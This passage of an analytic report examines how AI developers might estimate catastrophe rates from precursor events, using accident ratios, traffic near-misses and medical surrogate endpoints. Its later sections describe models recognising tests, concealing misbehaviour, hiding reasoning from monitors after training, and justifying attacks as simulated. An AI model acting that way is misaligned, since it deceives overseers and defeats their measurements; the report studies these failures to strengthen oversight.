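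With importance sampling, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude, so a tester who measures one wording precisely may know very little about another. Angell and colleagues still need to extrapolate across queries, and they use extreme value theory to predict the average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test.

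Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, reaches much rarer outputs, down to 1 in a billion for a fixed prompt. Most of their events are simple, such as whether a given word appears in the next 50 tokens, because they needed to be able to check the true probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next. By adding up these probabilities over ordinary runs, the researchers could measure how often a word would appear, even if it never appeared in those runs.

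The method defines the event with a yes-or-no question about the output and uses a separate signal to guide the search. The signal only has to push the model toward the event. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal for the whole sequence would be hard to write, but a signal for the delete command alone might be enough, since the event cannot happen without it. The search would then also produce delete commands from agents that had not gained extra permissions, but these would fail the yes-or-no test and would not be counted.

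The event must still be something that a program can recognise in the model's output, because the method has to label every sample and its correction covers only the words that the model generated. A program can recognise that the agent issued the delete command, but not that the company lost a billion dollars, because the loss also depends on the reviewer, the backups and the customers. For the payment company, the method might one day give a good estimate of a for a command that has never appeared in the logs, but it could not estimate c. Nobody has reliable probabilities for failures of this kind to check the method against.

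### Heinrich's accident ratio

The best-known attempt to estimate the frequency of severe events from milder ones comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. If that ratio were fixed, a factory could estimate its risk of major injuries by counting harmless accidents, and could halve the major injuries by halving the minor ones.

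Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the case files behind them are not available. Frank Bird, another insurance analyst, studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies in 1969 and found 10 minor injuries for every serious one, where Heinrich had 29. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of a serious injury, but a ratio that changes with the definition is of little use for prediction.

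The ratio of injuries to deaths has also changed over time. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell by two-thirds between 1992 and 2015, from 8.9 to 3.0 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of fatal injuries at work fell by about a third. Employers can leave a sprained wrist out of the records more easily than a death, so underreporting may explain part of the difference.

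The main reason to expect different ratios is that accidents have different causes. For example, a hypothetical factory has 1,000 trips and falls a year, of which 1 in 1,000 causes a major injury, and 10 contacts with live wiring, of which 1 in 5 causes one.

| | Accidents per year | Major injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,010 | 3 |
| After halving the trips and falls | 510 | 2.5 |
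| After making the wiring safe | 1,000 | 1 |

At the start there is one major injury for every 337 accidents, close to Heinrich's ratio. Better floors would halve the number of accidents and prevent one major injury every two years. Safer wiring would prevent two major injuries a year but hardly change the number of accidents, so a manager who watched only that number would choose the floors.

An explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with what makes a refinery explode.

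Heinrich's own claim was about similar accidents. A stable ratio is much more believable for one kind of accident with one cause, though it still has to come from data on that kind of accident.

### Predicting crashes from near collisions

Road-safety researchers have tested this kind of inference more thoroughly, because they can compare their estimates with real crashes. Police records miss some crashes, and crashes at any one junction are too rare to give good statistics quickly, so researchers also count near misses between road users, called traffic conflicts. *Evaluation of Roadside LiDAR-Based and Vision-Based Multi-Model All-Traffic Trajectory Data* lists several ways to measure these conflicts, including time to collision and post-encroachment time. Time to collision is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Post-encroachment time is the time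 between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there, so a value of zero means a crash.

Researchers fit an extreme-value distribution to the smallest gaps and calculate how often the gap would reach zero. They can choose those gaps in two ways. The block maxima approach splits the recording into equal periods and takes the closest call from each, while the peak-over-threshold approach takes every encounter closer than a set limit. For the second approach, the usual formula for the chance that an encounter goes past the limit by more than z is

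(1 + ξz/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape of the curve. When ξ is zero the formula becomes e^(−z/β).

Cameras at a hypothetical junction record 200 encounters with a gap of less than one second. Such encounters happen about 17,500 times a year. A crash is a gap of zero, so it passes this one-second threshold by a full second. The scale parameter β is 0.1 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Chance that such an encounter is a crash | Crashes per year |
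|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 1 in a million | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 5 |

With 200 encounters, an analyst usually can't tell neighbouring rows apart, yet the predicted crash rate is one every 60 years in one row and five a year in another. In the top row, the curve ends at a gap of zero, so crashes never happen.

Real studies have had mixed results. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* reviews several of them. An early study by Songchitruksa and Tarko used block maxima and gave promising estimates of the total number of crashes over several years. Zheng and colleagues compared block maxima with peak over threshold for lane changes on freeways. Peak over threshold did better, but the prediction error was relatively high compared with actual crashes. The paper still concludes that researchers can estimate crashes from conflicts.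 That seems fair for totals over long periods, and it is more than anyone has shown for Heinrich's ratio, but it doesn't justify much confidence in an estimate for a single junction.

### One scale and shared causes

Mild events can be used to estimate severe ones only if both lie on one continuous scale and share causes. Near collisions between cars meet these conditions better than counts of workplace injuries do. The gap between two cars has to become small before it reaches zero, and near collisions and crashes have many of the same causes, such as speed, poor visibility and misjudged distances. But the causes are only partly shared. In most near collisions somebody brakes or swerves in time, whereas a driver who has fallen asleep does neither, so crashes of that kind may be more common than the near collisions suggest.

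Some measurements of AI systems meet both conditions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The readability score runs continuously from simple to nearly unreadable text, and the same model produces all of it in response to the same prompt. Response length, which Eshra and colleagues used, is similar. Neither unreadable text nor a long response is a catastrophe, which is partly why both are easy to measure.

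Elicitation probabilities also lie on one scale, from near 0 to near 1, but whether they share causes depends on the queries. In the password experiment they do not, because an automated search produced the most dangerous queries, while templates produced the rest.

The payment company could log how many records the agent deletes by mistake each time and fit a curve to the largest mistakes. The number of deleted records is effectively a continuous scale, but small deletions mostly come from badly written search conditions, while the catastrophe in the example comes from an agent that uses a stolen password to get past the limits on its work. The curve would describe only the first problem. The financial loss also doesn't rise smoothly with the number of deleted records. While the backups work, restoring everything costs the company little, but the loss jumps when they fail.

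Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses a mathematical model in which harm stays at zero until some parameter of the system crosses a critical value, and then becomes very large. Such a system produces no small harms before the catastrophe, so there is nothing to extrapolate from. Perrier suggests monitoring the parameter instead, because in the model the chance of extreme harm is nearly the same as the chance of crossing the critical value. The paper has no data and doesn't specify what the parameter would be for a real AI system. Its theorem also assumes that harm is greatest just above the critical value, but in its worked example harm grows from zero at that point.

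The stages of AISI's simulated supply-chain attack run from mild to severe, but they do not form a scale of this kind. Nothing measures the distance between investigating a target and delivering malicious code, and agents that stop at the same stage may do so for different reasons. The flags from OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks don't support a fixed ratio of severe to mild flags either, since GPT-6 Astra had half as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol but about as many mild ones.

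The payment company does have one measurement that resembles the gap between two cars, which is the time left when a reviewer cancels a bad deletion. The reviewer has an hour, and the barrier fails if the time left reaches zero. If reviewers cancel every command in 1,000 drills, but have less than ten minutes left in 50 of them, the company can fit an exponential curve to those 50. If the curve has a scale of two minutes, the estimated failure rate is 0.05 × e^(−5), or about 1 in 3,000, which is about a ninth of the bound from the rule of three. But this estimate covers only failures caused by slow reviewers. If 1 alert in 1,000 goes to somebody who has left the company, nobody cancels the command. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 drills include no such alert, in which case the company would miss the problem and its estimate would be about a quarter of the true failure rate.

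## When a precursor rate tracks the catastrophe rate

Even if the payment company has found every missed report, so that its value for a is correct, it can use a to track its risk only if two linking assumptions hold. These assumptions connect the precursor rate to the catastrophe rate in P(C) = a·c + u. **Coverage** means that few catastrophes bypass the precursor, so u is small compared with a·c. **Stability** means that c stays the same across models, versions and settings.

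### Coverage

Suppose the agent exceeds its authority in 1 run in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 of these breaches ends in catastrophe, and u is 1 in 100 million. The company then cuts the breach rate 100-fold.

| Expected catastrophes in a billion runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a breach (a·c) | 100 | 1 |
| Without a breach (u) | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 11 |

The precursor rate falls by 99%, but the risk falls only tenfold. Stopping the remaining breaches would prevent only one more catastrophe per billion runs. As the company prevents more breaches, the share of catastrophes preceded by a breach also falls, from 91% to 9%, so a company that kept monitoring only breaches would miss nearly all of the remaining risk.

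One argument for coverage is that severe accidents without precursors are rare, as Corcoran (2004) claims in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*. Hot gas had leaked past the space shuttle Challenger's O-ring seals on earlier launches, and Concorde had about half a dozen recorded incidents involving runway debris or burst tyres before its fatal crash.

This supports coverage less than it seems to. Corcoran counts as a precursor any situation that has some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one, and an investigator who knows how an accident happened can nearly always find such a situation. He lists 18 for the damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse, including poor regulatory oversight and two that he says nobody could have known about directly. Coverage requires an event that somebody chose and counted before the accident. In Corcoran's examples, the people in charge had not recognised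 the precursors as threats, so an estimate made at the time would have left much of that risk in u.

A direct test of coverage would be to check how many catastrophes had the precursor. To show with 95% confidence that the precursor comes before at least 90% of catastrophes, an analyst would need 29 catastrophes, all with the precursor. No company will have that evidence in time, but companies can get two weaker kinds.

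A developer can try to design a system so that every catastrophe of a given kind must involve a precursor event that can be counted. If only the administrator's account can delete or overwrite live records, and the system logs every use of that account, then no agent can destroy the records without leaving a countable event. Engineers can check this before anything goes wrong. However, the guarantee would not cover a flaw in the database software or an agent that ruins the records through changes it has permission to make.

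The company can also ask a red team to destroy a simulated copy of the records without triggering the precursor. If the team succeeds, it has found a gap. If it fails, the company learns less, because a capable agent may think of routes the team missed, as agents in the milestone experiments did when they reached the final answer by routes the testers had not laid out. Before a catastrophe, it is therefore much easier to show that coverage is bad than that it is good.

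### Stability

Now suppose that u is negligible, and the company has to choose between two models.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor rate a | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conditional probability c | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Catastrophe rate a·c | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

The new model has a tenth as many precursors but ten times the risk, so a company that chose between the models by precursor rate would choose the riskier one.

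A difference this large can arise without any change in the barriers. In a million runs, the old model might commit 990 careless breaches that never lead to catastrophe and 10 deliberate ones that each have a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The average c over all 1,000 breaches is then 1 in 10,000. If the new model commits no careless breaches but 100 deliberate ones in a million runs, it matches the figures in the table. A training method that removed only the old model's careless breaches would cut the precursor rate 100-fold and leave the risk unchanged.

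A small difference in c, the chance that a flagged action ends in serious harm, can reverse a ranking of models by their precursor rates. In OpenAI's figures for its own models, GPT-6 Astra received fewer than half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is therefore the safer model by this measure unless its flagged actions are more than about 2.1 times as likely to end in serious harm. Astra's much better results in AISI's test on a simulated company network don't measure that ratio, but they are a reason not to assume that c is the same for both models.

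The setting matters as well as the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Most safety benchmarks are far removed from such settings. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 68% test a model with isolated, single-turn exchanges. It calls the scores a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because a prompt stands in for the safety concept and a number stands in for the model's response.

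Before a catastrophe, the company can gather evidence of stability for only part of the path. It can repeat its drills for every new version, measure how often the reviewer and the backups fail, and continue saved runs to see what the agent does after a breach. It can't observe how often losing the records costs more than a billion dollars. The nuclear regulator depends less on stability because it scores each event with a model of the plant where it happened, rather than applying one value of c to the whole industry.

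### Ranking models and estimating their risk

If c and u are the same for two models, the one with fewer precursors is safer, so a company can rank them without knowing c. The company needs the value of c to estimate either model's risk and judge whether that model is safe enough.

When c might differ between versions, the size of the gap in precursor rates matters. If u is negligible, a version with k times fewer precursors is safer as long as its c is less than k times as large. Suppose the company's drills suggest that c varies by no more than a factor of ten between versions. A version with half as many precursors could then easily be more dangerous, while a version with 100 times fewer would be safer if the factor of ten is right.

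The value of u can affect the order of two models only if it changes. In the coverage example, after the company has cut breaches 100-fold, a 10% rise in u would add as many catastrophes as the remaining breaches cause.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have the most developed theory of stand-in outcomes. A trial that waits for patients to die can take many years, so researchers often measure something that happens sooner, such as whether a tumour shrinks. They call this measurement a **surrogate endpoint** and the outcome they care about the **true endpoint**.

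*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposes a strict definition, under which a measurement is a surrogate only if a test for a difference between treatments on that measurement is also a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint. When the true endpoint is death, patients with the same surrogate history must have the same death rate whichever treatment they received, and the surrogate must carry some information about the risk of death.

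Prentice applied this criterion to breast cancer screening, with a diagnosis of advanced cancer as the surrogate for death. Among women without the diagnosis, the death rate must be the same whether or not they were screened, and likewise among women with it. Prentice takes the first condition to mean, in practice, that "advanced" must be defined broadly enough that the cancers left out carry very little risk. The second requires a definition strict enough to pick out equally dangerous cancers in screened and unscreened women.

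These demands correspond closely to coverage and stability, and Prentice points out that meeting one makes it harder to meet the other. The payment company faces the same tradeoff, because a broad event covers more paths to disaster than a narrow one but has a less stable c.

A surrogate is also valid only for particular comparisons. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might serve to compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not two that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a count of unauthorised commands might be a fair way to compare two sets of written instructions for the same agent, but it would be a poor way to compare an agent that has access to the backups with one that does not.

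Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many measurements would meet his criteria. He cited a large heart-disease trial in which the treated group improved on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for writing up trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

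### The arrhythmia trial

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. It enrolled patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, and randomly assigned them to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo.

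Investigators stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
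| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about five extra deaths for every 100 patients, most of them the kind the drugs were meant to prevent. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that investigators also ended the trial of the third drug, moricizine, early, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

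The investigators did not know how the drugs killed people, but non-fatal events, such as further heart attacks and heart failure, were about equally common in both groups. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a review of the drug's dangers, reports that arrhythmia and restricted blood flow to the heart occurred at similar rates in the two groups, but that more of these events were fatal among patients on the drugs. In the identity, the rate of serious events a stayed about the same and c rose.

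*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by extending the trial's result to patients with other heart conditions without direct evidence. Evidence that a surrogate does or does not predict an outcome in one group may not apply to another.

### The surrogate paradox

CAST is the best-known example of the **surrogate paradox**, which *Criteria for surrogate end points* defines as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper shows that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the criteria statisticians had proposed.

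The payment company could run into the paradox if it required the agent to get staff approval before taking any step outside its task. Suppose breaches then fall tenfold, so catastrophes that follow a breach fall from 100 to 10 per billion runs. But busy staff approve some harmful requests, and an approved step no longer counts as a breach. If catastrophes without a breach rise from 10 to 200 per billion runs, the total rises from 110 to 210. A catastrophe is still about 500 times as likely in a run with a breach as in a run without one, so the company could correctly treat each breach as a warning sign and wrongly conclude from the fall in breaches that the rule had made the agent safer.

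In this example the rule has a harmful effect that does not pass through the precursor. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one of three ways the paradox can arise. Another is a hidden factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For instance, a badly damaged heart could cause both extra beats and sudden death, and suppressing the beats would not repair the damage. The third is a treatment that improves the surrogate in some patients and the true outcome in different ones.

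### How trials validate a surrogate

Medical statisticians now test a surrogate at two levels. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, call the first individual-level surrogacy, where patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the final outcome. The second is trial-level surrogacy, where researchers can predict a treatment's effect on the final outcome from its effect on the surrogate. To measure trial-level surrogacy, statisticians collect many randomised trials and calculate R², the share of the variation in the treatments' effects on the outcome that their effects on the surrogate explain. An R² of 1 would allow perfect prediction.

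A surrogate can predict which patients will do well but fail to predict which treatments will work. Some breast cancer patients who take drugs before surgery have no invasive cancer left in the samples the surgeon removes. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those patients had less than half the risk of a relapse or similar event (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But how much a treatment raised the share of cancer-free samples barely predicted whether it would prevent relapses (a trial-level R² of 0.03). For another kind of breast cancer treatment, survival without disease was a good surrogate for overall survival. Eight trials with 21,480 patients gave an R² of 0.85, though the confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 1.

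Most arguments about AI precursors are at the individual level. For example, an agent that steals a password is plausibly more dangerous in that run than one that does not. This supports using the theft as an alarm, but a company comparing versions of an agent needs the trial-level claim that versions with fewer thefts cause fewer catastrophes.

Buyse and colleagues consider doctors' reactions perhaps the most important reason why the two levels differ. If patients who respond badly to a first treatment then get a stronger one, good and bad first treatments may lead to similar final outcomes. An AI company that suspends an agent after each detected breach similarly lowers c, so a value of c from a closely watched agent could be too low for an unwatched one.

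A validated link between a precursor and an outcome can later weaken. In advanced colorectal cancer, time to disease progression was an excellent surrogate for survival in ten early trials, with an R² of 0.98, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues connect the drop to new treatments that patients could receive after progression. This is a failure of stability, because what happened after progression had changed even though the surrogate was the same.

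All of these methods need trials that recorded the true endpoint, and AI companies have no such trials. An analyst would need about 65 catastrophes in total to detect a twofold difference in catastrophe rates between two versions by the usual statistical standards, and a trial-level analysis would need many such comparisons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that nobody can identify a divergence between a proxy and its target without measuring both.

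Medicine also has a later check. US regulators can approve a drug early based on a surrogate and ask for evidence on the real outcome afterwards. According to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), many of these drugs never reach full approval. An AI developer that releases a model because its precursor rate is low has no equivalent follow-up and can only wait to see whether a catastrophe happens.

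Trial-level surrogacy can be useful for outcomes that companies observe often. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers it for the offline evaluation of systems built on language models, where the true endpoint could be whether a customer comes back. For more serious harms, Touzet and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop validated mappings from laboratory tests to real-world risk.

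### Validating against a less severe outcome

One substitute is to check the precursor against a milder outcome on the same path. The payment company has no catastrophes, but it may have outages, in which a bad deletion gets past the reviewer and staff restore the records from backups. If versions of the agent that issue fewer delete commands also cause fewer outages, the company has evidence that the path from command to deletion is stable.

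That evidence does not cover the backups, and a milder outcome can even become less common as catastrophes become more common. Suppose the reviewer misses 1 command in 10 and the backups fail 1 time in 10. Out of 100 delete commands, the company would expect nine outages and one catastrophe. A new version of the agent tends to clear out old backups to save space, so the backups now fail half the time, and the company would expect five outages and five catastrophes per 100 commands. After a handful of commands from the new version, the company would probably have had no catastrophe yet, and the lower outage rate would look like an improvement.

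If the CAST investigators had counted only non-fatal heart problems, they would have found little difference between the groups. Disease-free survival was a much better proxy for deaths in breast cancer, which researchers know because they also counted the deaths. Using it could halve the time needed to analyse a trial.

Corcoran is more optimistic. He writes that minor infractions generally have the same causes as serious accidents, and that events become about ten times rarer with each step up in severity, from infractions to compromises to near misses to accidents. He calls the factor of ten anecdotal. Taken literally, it implies one accident per 1,000 infractions. If the true factor at each step could be anywhere from 3 to 30, there could be anywhere from one accident per 27 infractions to one per 27,000, even before allowing for the different causes that made Heinrich's ratio unreliable.

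The substitute is most reliable when few barriers separate the milder outcome from the catastrophe and the company can test those barriers in drills. A precursor that doesn't predict even the milder outcome should not be used to rank models.

### Counting several precursors

The company could also improve coverage by counting precursors on different paths. Prentice allowed a surrogate to consist of several measurements. *Criteria for multiple surrogates*, the abstract of a talk at SUSTech, a Chinese university, explains that this can be necessary because criteria for a single surrogate assume that there is only one path from the treatment to the outcome and that the surrogate lies on it.

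In the coverage example, ten catastrophes per billion runs happen without a breach of authority. Suppose eight of these come from bulk updates that the agent has permission to make but gets badly wrong. If the company also counts bad updates, only two catastrophes per billion runs remain uncovered. After cutting breaches 100-fold, it could see that bad updates had become the main source of catastrophes. Cutting bad updates tenfold would then lower the total from 11 to 3.8 per billion runs. The company would have to count a run with both precursors only once, to avoid the double counting that affected the nuclear estimates.

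Two precursor rates can move in opposite directions, and the company then needs c for both. Suppose a new version has half as many breaches and twice as many bad updates. With the numbers above, expected catastrophes fall from 110 to 68 per billion runs. If a bad update were ten times as likely to end in catastrophe, expected catastrophes would instead rise from 182 to 212. In medicine, researchers can estimate such weights from past trials. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes such methods, but they too rely on trials that measured the final outcome.

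Agreement among precursors is more useful. If one version does better on every precursor count, it can be more dangerous overall only if its c is worse on at least one path or its u is higher. Agreement is weaker evidence when the counts share a common cause, such as a single monitor that misses the same kind of behaviour on every path. Adding more precursors also doesn't cover the paths that nobody has thought of.

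### Claiming only an upper bound

The company could give up on knowing c and claim only that it never exceeds some maximum. If c is at most c_max and u is at most u_max for every version and setting, then

P(C) ≤ a × c_max + u_max

This is a weaker claim than stability, because c can vary freely below the maximum. The simplest choice is c_max = 1, which treats every precursor as ending in catastrophe and so cannot be too low, but it doesn't help here. The company's ten delete commands in 10 million runs are consistent with a rate of up to 1.7 in a million. Its clean record already gives a tighter upper limit of 3 in 10 million, because it has seen fewer catastrophes than delete commands.

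The company needs evidence to lower the maximum. Suppose it runs 100 drills of the whole sequence after a delete command, and the barriers hold every time. That limits c to about 3 in 100, and a·c to about 5 in 100 million. But the clean record by itself limits u only to 3 in 10 million, so the bound on the total would not improve. To lower that bound, the company has to show in some other way that u is small, such as by the design argument for coverage.

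The drills also have to represent the worst case. As with the milestone bound in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the limit has to hold whatever the agent has done or learned so far, not just on average. The payment company therefore can't use 100 drills with today's agent to set a limit for next year's agent, which might learn to alter the backups before it deletes anything.

An upper bound can help decide whether a model meets a fixed safety limit, but it can't rank models. If one model has a bound of 1 in a million and a true risk of 1 in a billion, and another has a bound of 1 in 10 million and a true risk just below its bound, the second is almost 100 times as dangerous despite its lower bound.

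## How the measured system and its developer change the precursor rate

The staff of a nuclear plant may care about their scores, but a diesel generator that fails 1 time in 50 does so whether or not an inspector is watching. An AI model, by contrast, may behave differently when its input looks like a test, and training may remove the behavior that testers count without removing its cause. The developer also decides which events to log, fix and publish. Any of these can change the measured precursor rate without changing the probability of a catastrophe.

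### Models that can recognise a test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often measure it by counting how often the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a rise in such statements during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the share of samples with such statements rose from 2% to 20.6%. According to a March 2026 follow-up by OpenAI, this part of the training came before any safety training and did not include alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

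More recent models can identify almost any conventional test when asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

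The model stated its awareness much less often while it was doing the tests. In tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), GPT-5.2 said it was being tested in 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about an interaction does not reveal whether it recognised the test while it was answering. Counting a model's statements gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down.

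A model's awareness that it is being tested affects the precursor rate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 (altered its internal activations as it ran) so that it stated this awareness less often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios that tempted it to. According to Bharadwaj, AISI and the company Goodfire found that newer open-weight models state their awareness more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

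Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% between their compliance when they seemed to be observed and when they did not. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model stated its awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

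### Tests can overstate the precursor rate

Testing can make the measured precursor rate too low or too high. The usual worry is that it will be too low because models behave better in tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

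The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. The researchers caution that they could only approximately match the test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

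A hypothetical model respects warnings 46% of the time in the test and 83% in real use. If the precursor is an ignored warning, the test gives a rate of 54%, about three times the true rate of 17%. An analyst who assumed that models behave better in tests than in real use would adjust the rate upward and increase the error. Comparisons between models were more reliable. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored higher on the test also tended to do better in production.

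Models also mistake real use for a test. In the Codex study, they stated that they were being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. This can distort measurements and add real risk, because a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real-world consequences, as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes. AISI found a similar problem in Mythos 5, which justified its attacks by arguing that the targets were simulated.

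### What a passed test is worth

A company can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a passed test should reassure it. Say that a model conceals if it behaves well when its input looks like a test and worse otherwise. Suppose the company starts with a 10% probability that its model conceals, and a safe model passes the test 90% of the time. If a concealing model passes with probability q, then

P(conceals | pass) = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9 × 0.9)

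| q, the chance that a concealing model passes | Probability of concealment after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 50% |

If a concealing model passes as often as a safe one, the result gives no evidence about concealment. If it passes only half the time, a pass lowers the probability of concealment from 10% to about 6%. In the top row, a pass slightly raises that probability because the concealing model makes fewer mistakes in the test than a safe model does.

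Passing a test can be informative and still leave most of the estimated risk in place. Suppose a safe model causes a catastrophe in 1 run in a billion and a concealing model in 1 run in a million. Before the test, the average estimated rate is about 1 in 10 million, nearly all of it from the possibility of concealment. A pass with q at 50% lowers the average to about 6 in 100 million. A company that treated the pass as proof of safety would report 1 in a billion, about 60 times lower.

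More tests help if a concealing model's results on them are independent. Ten passes in a row would then lower the probability of concealment to about 1 in 3,200. But suppose half of all concealing models recognise every test in the suite and pass as often as a safe model, while the other half always fail. One pass would rule out the models that always fail, but further passes would leave the probability of concealment at about 5%.

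The company cannot measure q directly, because that would require a set of models it knows to be concealing. Researchers instead build model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular property in order to study it. The value of q measured in such a model may not apply to one that acquired the property by accident.

### Training against a visible sign

When testers find a problem, developers often train the model against it. If the visible sign then disappears, the model may have stopped misbehaving or may only have stopped showing the sign. OpenAI's follow-up on o3 compares a version from late in its capability training with the released version, which had also gone through safety training. In each test scenario, the researchers measured misbehaviour and "metagaming", their term for reasoning about graders or oversight outside the story of the scenario.

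| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model is under pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| The model learns that a high score will block its release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the log scenario, both rates fell almost to zero. OpenAI writes that the model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about graders, and that OpenAI could not yet tell which. In the other scenario both rates rose, and in a third, an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed (62.1% to 58.3%). This is a before-and-after comparison of one model. A direct test would penalise the visible sign in one copy of a model but not in another.

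OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning, or against detectors that read its internal activations, may make the model better at avoiding detection. During its training, o3 increasingly used words such as "scoreboard" to refer to graders, which researchers noticed only after extensive manual review. A monitor that searched only for words like "test" would have undercounted these references.

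A model can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use without writing that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during tests. Other researchers sampled its answers and found cases where it added the hints without stating that it was in a test.

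The payment company from the earlier examples could keep one measurement out of training to check whether training prevents breaches or only hides them. Suppose its agent commits 10,000 breaches of authority in 10 million runs and announces half of them in its reasoning. The company trains the agent until the announcements stop. The server logs, which record every folder the agent opens, would then show 5,000 breaches if training stopped the announced breaches themselves, and still 10,000 if it stopped only the announcements. The check works only if the company never trains the agent on the server logs.

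Repeated rounds of training can distort a monitor's count of breaches even if the agent does not learn to hide them. Suppose the agent commits 900 careless breaches, of which the monitor catches 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which it catches 10%. The monitor records 820. If training on the recorded cases removes all the careless breaches and none of the subtle ones, the monitor then records 10, an 82-fold drop, although the actual number of breaches has fallen only tenfold.

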